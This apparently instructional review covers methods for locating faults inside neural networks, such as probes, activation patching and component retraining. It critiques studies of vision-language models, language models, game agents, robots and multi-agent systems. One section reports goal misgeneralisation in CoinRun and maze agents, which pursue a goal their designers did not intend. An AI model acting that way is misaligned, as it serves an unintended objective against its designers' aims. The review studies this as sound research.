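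*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures in which an object's colour conflicts with the colour a model has learned to expect. It patches internal states in both directions between runs that relied on the expectation and runs that relied on the picture. If a state from an expectation run shifts a picture run towards the expected colour, that state carries the expectation. The reverse swap tests whether a state carries the colour shown in the picture.

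When patching has no effect, the researchers may have patched too little. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model has to name the colour of the square on one side of another square. Patching only the parts of the visual input covering the squares did not reliably change the answer. Also patching the strips of background around them switched it immediately, because information about the squares' order was spread across the background.

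### Replacing or retraining a component

Another method is to supply a better component and count how many errors disappear. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) does this with vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. It counts how many of a model's errors disappear when the model itself reasons from better visual information, and how many disappear when a stronger reasoner works from the model's own visual information.

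The paper describes the results as errors recoverable in one way or the other, and doesn't label the tasks as tests of perception or reasoning. This choice seems right because some errors may be recoverable in both ways, as with the frog and the pellet.

Researchers can also retrain one component and keep the others fixed. This shows where a change helps most, but not where the fault was, since one component can learn to make up for a defect in another. Some components compensate for defects without retraining. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that a model's language component could largely recover the performance lost when experiments weakened its visual representations.

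### When a probe scores 90% and the network 60%

Suppose researchers test a network on 100 diagrams and ask which way the arrow points in each. The network answers 60 correctly, while a probe on one of its middle layers gets 90 right. The probe is wrong on only 10 diagrams, so the right direction was readable in that layer for at least 30 of the network's 40 wrong answers. This suggests that the earlier layers did their job as producer, and that the fault lies in the consumer, the later layers that turn the middle layer's state into an answer.

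But the later layers may never use what the probe reads. They might compute the answer from another state that carries the direction poorly, or rely mostly on the wording of the question.

To decide, the researchers can pair each diagram with a copy whose arrow is reversed, and swap only the part of the state that the probe reads. Swapping the whole layer would prove little, because everything later would then depend on the other diagram. They should check that the swap reverses the probe's reading. They should also try random changes of the same size, to see how often any disturbance changes the answer.

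| Result of the swap | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The answer usually reverses on the 60 diagrams the network got right, but not on the 40 it got wrong | A fault in the consumer, which can use the information but did not do so on those 40 |
| The answer usually reverses on all the diagrams | A fault in the consumer, which uses the information but sometimes draws the wrong answer from it |
| The answer rarely reverses on any of them | The network doesn't use this information for the task, or has another copy of it elsewhere |
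| Random changes reverse the answer just as often | Neither explanation, because the swap may only have disturbed the network |

If the third result holds because the network doesn't use the information, it's less clear that any part is at fault. The designers wanted the network to answer questions about arrows, so it has a functional insufficiency. But its later layers did not misuse a signal they normally rely on.

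### Vision-language models that do worse than their own encoders

In a typical vision-language model, a visual encoder turns the picture into activations, a projector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. The encoder is the producer here, and the language model is the consumer.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with a direct readout from their encoders. They joined each of four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, and kept the encoders fixed while training the projectors, so each encoder was identical in both tests.

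They chose six tasks that depend on the picture rather than on background knowledge. In three of them, the model sees a marked point in one picture and has to choose the matching point from four in another. The match may be the same part of a different animal (semantic correspondence), a part with the same use, such as a handle (object affordance), or the same spot in different light or from another angle (low-level matching). The other tasks are to choose the nearer of two objects, the picture in the same artistic style, and the odd object out. These are the results for one encoder, DINOv2:

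| Task | Direct readout | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Object affordance | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Nearer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Artistic style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

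The whole model did little better with a picture than without one, and on two tasks it did worse. It also tended to favour the same answer options whether or not it had a picture.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where performance dropped. Readouts from the projector and from most layers of the language model still worked about as well, although some fell sharply at the last layer. To rule out bad wording, they added trainable inputs to the question, but this helped only slightly. They then retrained each component separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million weights each time. Retraining the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, though the gains on the odd-object task were small.

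Retraining the language model also reduced its preference for certain options. This preference was measured by comparing how often the model chose each option with how often that option was right. On low-level matching, the measure was 0.49 before retraining, 0.12 after retraining the language model, 0.36 after retraining the projector, and 0.50 after retraining the encoder.

This is good evidence that the language model was the bottleneck. However, for the matching tasks, the researchers supplied a step that the language model would have had to learn in some equivalent form. They compared the encoder's activations at the marked points and chose the most similar pair. The results show that the encoder supplied enough information for a simple consumer to do well, but not that the language model ever had the ability to use it. Retraining may therefore have taught it a new skill instead of repairing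 an old one.

### What the 2026 studies add

Yoshida and colleagues found a similar gap with arrows in simple diagrams. The model Qwen3-VL-8B was right 81.2% of the time about whether two nodes were connected, but only 53.9% of the time about the arrow's direction, where guessing gives 50%. Their probes could still detect the direction better than chance.

They counted any accuracy above chance as success and scored each layer by its best position, which is a low standard. With 200 test diagrams and several hundred positions, luck alone could raise accuracy at the best position to about 60%. More convincingly, accuracy for most of the facts they tested rose sharply at the words in the question that named the relevant nodes. They also corrupted the states that the probes read best and found that these states contributed to the model's answers for some facts but not all.

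*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to divide a counting error between vision and language. The probe checks each point on a Go board for a black stone, and the researchers add up its detections. If there are 30 stones, the probe detects 29 and the model answers "24", the method attributes an error of 1 to vision and an error of 5 to language. If the probe detected 25 and the model answered "30", the two errors of 5 would cancel out and the answer would be correct, as can happen in people who have adapted to prisms. The method assumes that the model's answer depends on something like the probe's total, which only an intervention could confirm.

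In two papers, Genpei Zhang claims a wide gap between the information vision-language models encode and what they output, but neither paper establishes it. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that mattered most to the question. On 83 items, probes on six models' encoders distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72–79% accuracy, but the models changed their answers on only 2–11% of the items.

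The probes in that study detected whether a picture was blurred, not the answer to the question. A person who can still recognise a blurred bus has no reason to change their answer. Zhang also chose the 83 items because blurring hardly affected one of the models. On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of the items where blurring mattered least, so ignoring the blur usually did no harm. But it made no errors on the items where blurring mattered most.

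In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) applied the final step of three models to their middle layers to see what each model would answer if it stopped there. On 68–91% of the models' errors on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, at least one middle layer gave the right answer. But the middle layers gave "yes" in nearly all the cases where a model wrongly answered "no", and gave "no" in fewer than 5% of the cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Layers that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce the same pattern.

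Zhang also patched the middle layers. This produced the right answer in 0 of 50 attempts for one model, 0 of 44 for another and at most 1 of 50 for the third. Zhang concludes that the information in these layers has no effect on the answer.

The design of this test can't support that conclusion. Suppose a picture contains a dog and the model wrongly answers "no". Zhang replaced the model's middle state with one from a picture whose correct answer was "no". Even if that state fully controlled the answer, we would expect the model to keep answering "no". Zhang excluded pairs of pictures with the same correct answer because the new state might impose its own answer, but that result would have been evidence that the state controls the output.

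Patching one small part of the third model did change some answers, and in a follow-up with 50 pairs it changed 32%. Random noise of the same size changed 14%, and patching a neighbouring part changed none. The difference between patching and noise was not quite statistically significant, so some of the effect may have come from disturbance alone.

Better evidence comes from changes that make a model's answers more accurate. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used a model's own deeper layers to find the relevant part of a picture, then highlighted it by masking. This improved accuracy in four model families without further training. The models therefore already had information about where the relevant part was, but had not fully used it.

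In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) match the remedy to the stage that their probes identify as weak. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the wrong colour for a swim ring, so they let it take in more visual detail. For a geometry problem, they had it reason step by step, and for a picture of a pig with an altered number of legs, they had it locate the relevant part first. If the chosen remedy works and the others don't, this supports the diagnosis much more than the probe alone does.

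A model may also represent parts of an answer without representing the whole. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) uses tasks in which several components have to form a valid solution. It scores probes by the chance that they rate a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In a large version of the task, probes scored 0.69–0.73 on whether a component belonged to the solution, but only 0.52–0.61 on whether the model's whole answer would be right. The paper therefore does not conclude that the models had solved the task internally.

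### Language models that miss an answer their states favour

Similar claims about text-only models are older. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. How well the probes did depended on which part of the reply they were applied to. For one model on trivia questions, the probe scored 0.71 on the same measure when applied to the last word of a reply, but 0.85 when applied to the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

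They then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose the best answer. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those the model usually got wrong and only occasionally got right. They concluded that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently output a wrong one.

The experiment supports the weaker claim that the model's states differ between right and wrong answers once the model has produced them. Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. The probe also learned from answers that people or programs had already marked as right or wrong, so some of its success may come from those marks.

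The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Much of their apparent success on new tasks was no better than the model's own output probabilities could achieve. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. The probes may instead pick up cues that happen to go with correct answers in one kind of task.

*Inside-Out*, a 2025 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, supports the claim of a gap between what probes find inside a model and what the model outputs. On average, probes ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 40% more often than the models' own outputs did. For some questions, a probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Those failures are therefore unlikely to be due to bad luck in choosing words, but the evidence still comes from a probe.

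Also in 2025, Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues found a limit to what such probes can detect. When a model produces a falsehood based on real associations, for example by saying that someone was born in the city where they worked, its internal states look much like those behind correct answers. Probes distinguish false answers from correct ones more easily when the false answers have little to do with what the model has learned about the subject. The probes may therefore detect whether the model has recalled something rather than whether its answer is true.

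Interventions give some evidence that states of this kind affect the output. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted a model's activations in directions that probes had associated with truth, and its share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. But a shift that makes a model generally more cautious could also improve its score, so the result doesn't show that the model had the right answer to each question and failed to use it.

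### Did the agent miss the coin?

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin at the right end of each level. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play it. They found groups of activations that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and estimated how much each group raised or lowered the network's prediction of success. They then edited the network's weights to remove the response to one hazard. The edited agent hit that hazard far more often, which confirmed that the original network had used the response to avoid the hazard.

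In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a version of the game with the coin at the end of each level, then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent still avoided hazards and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

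The agent's route doesn't show whether it misperceived the coin. In training, running to the end always led to the coin, so the network may never have developed a state that represents coins. Or it may have developed one but not used it to choose where to go. Or the end of the level may have activated a state that means "coin", in which case the agent was pursuing coins and misrepresented where they were.

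Some evidence suggests that the agent was not simply blind to the coin. Hilton's agent, also trained with the coin at the end of the level, did respond to coins, though it was a different network. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small percentage of training levels, their agent missed it much less often, so this kind of network can learn to find coins. To find out what the original agent did, one would have to find a state that tracks the coin, change it and see whether the agent's route changes.

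Another of Langosco's agents, a mouse, learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues found eleven sets of activations that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing these activations. So the network carried and used information about the cheese, but it also tended to steer the mouse to the corner. At least some of the mouse's errors were therefore not failures to detect the cheese.

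Going to the corner was a failure by the designers' standard. But if training retained the habit because it led to cheese, then by the standard set by training, the habit was working normally in an environment where it no longer led to cheese.

### Robots and agents that take many steps

Many robots now run on a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), by Senyu Fei and colleagues, tested such networks by changing one feature of a task at a time. Their success rate fell from about 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. Changing the instruction had little effect, and further tests showed that the networks tended to ignore it.

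Moving the camera changes which movement suits a given image, as rotating the eye did for Sperry's frogs. The network might locate the cup correctly within the picture and still move the arm as if the camera had not moved, so the camera failures may not be failures of perception.

Errors are easier to sort when an agent writes down what it sees and plans. *EmbodiedBench* (2025), by Rui Yang and colleagues, divided a sample of one model's failures into errors of perception, reasoning and planning. Planning errors were the most common. Perception errors made up a much larger share when the model controlled a robot arm directly than when it chose from ready-made household actions. The proportions depend on the available actions as well as on the model, because a ready-made action such as "pick up the cup" finds the cup's exact position for the model.

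*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, lists 14 kinds of failure in systems where several language-model agents work together on long computer tasks, covering poor system design, poor coordination and inadequate checking. After refining the definitions together, human annotators classified failures with an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that applied the list agreed with the human annotators at 0.77.

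Agreement is much lower on which error caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Human annotators marked this step in the records of 127 systems. The best automatic method for identifying the responsible agent agreed with the annotators 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the exact step agreed with them only 14.2% of the time.

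This is consistent with the high agreement that Cemri and colleagues found. Two people can agree that a record contains a bad plan and a misread web page but disagree about which one changed the outcome. That depends on what would have happened without each error, which annotators who only read the record have to guess.

Researchers can replace some of this guesswork by correcting a step and running the task again. In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025), Kunlun Zhu and colleagues identified the step where an agent first went badly wrong, gave the agent feedback on that step, and let it continue from there. This raised success rates by up to 26% in relative terms. A successful rerun is evidence that correcting the step was enough, provided the agent succeeds less often when it retries without the feedback. It doesn't show that the other steps were sound, since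 the agent may have compensated for an error in one of them.
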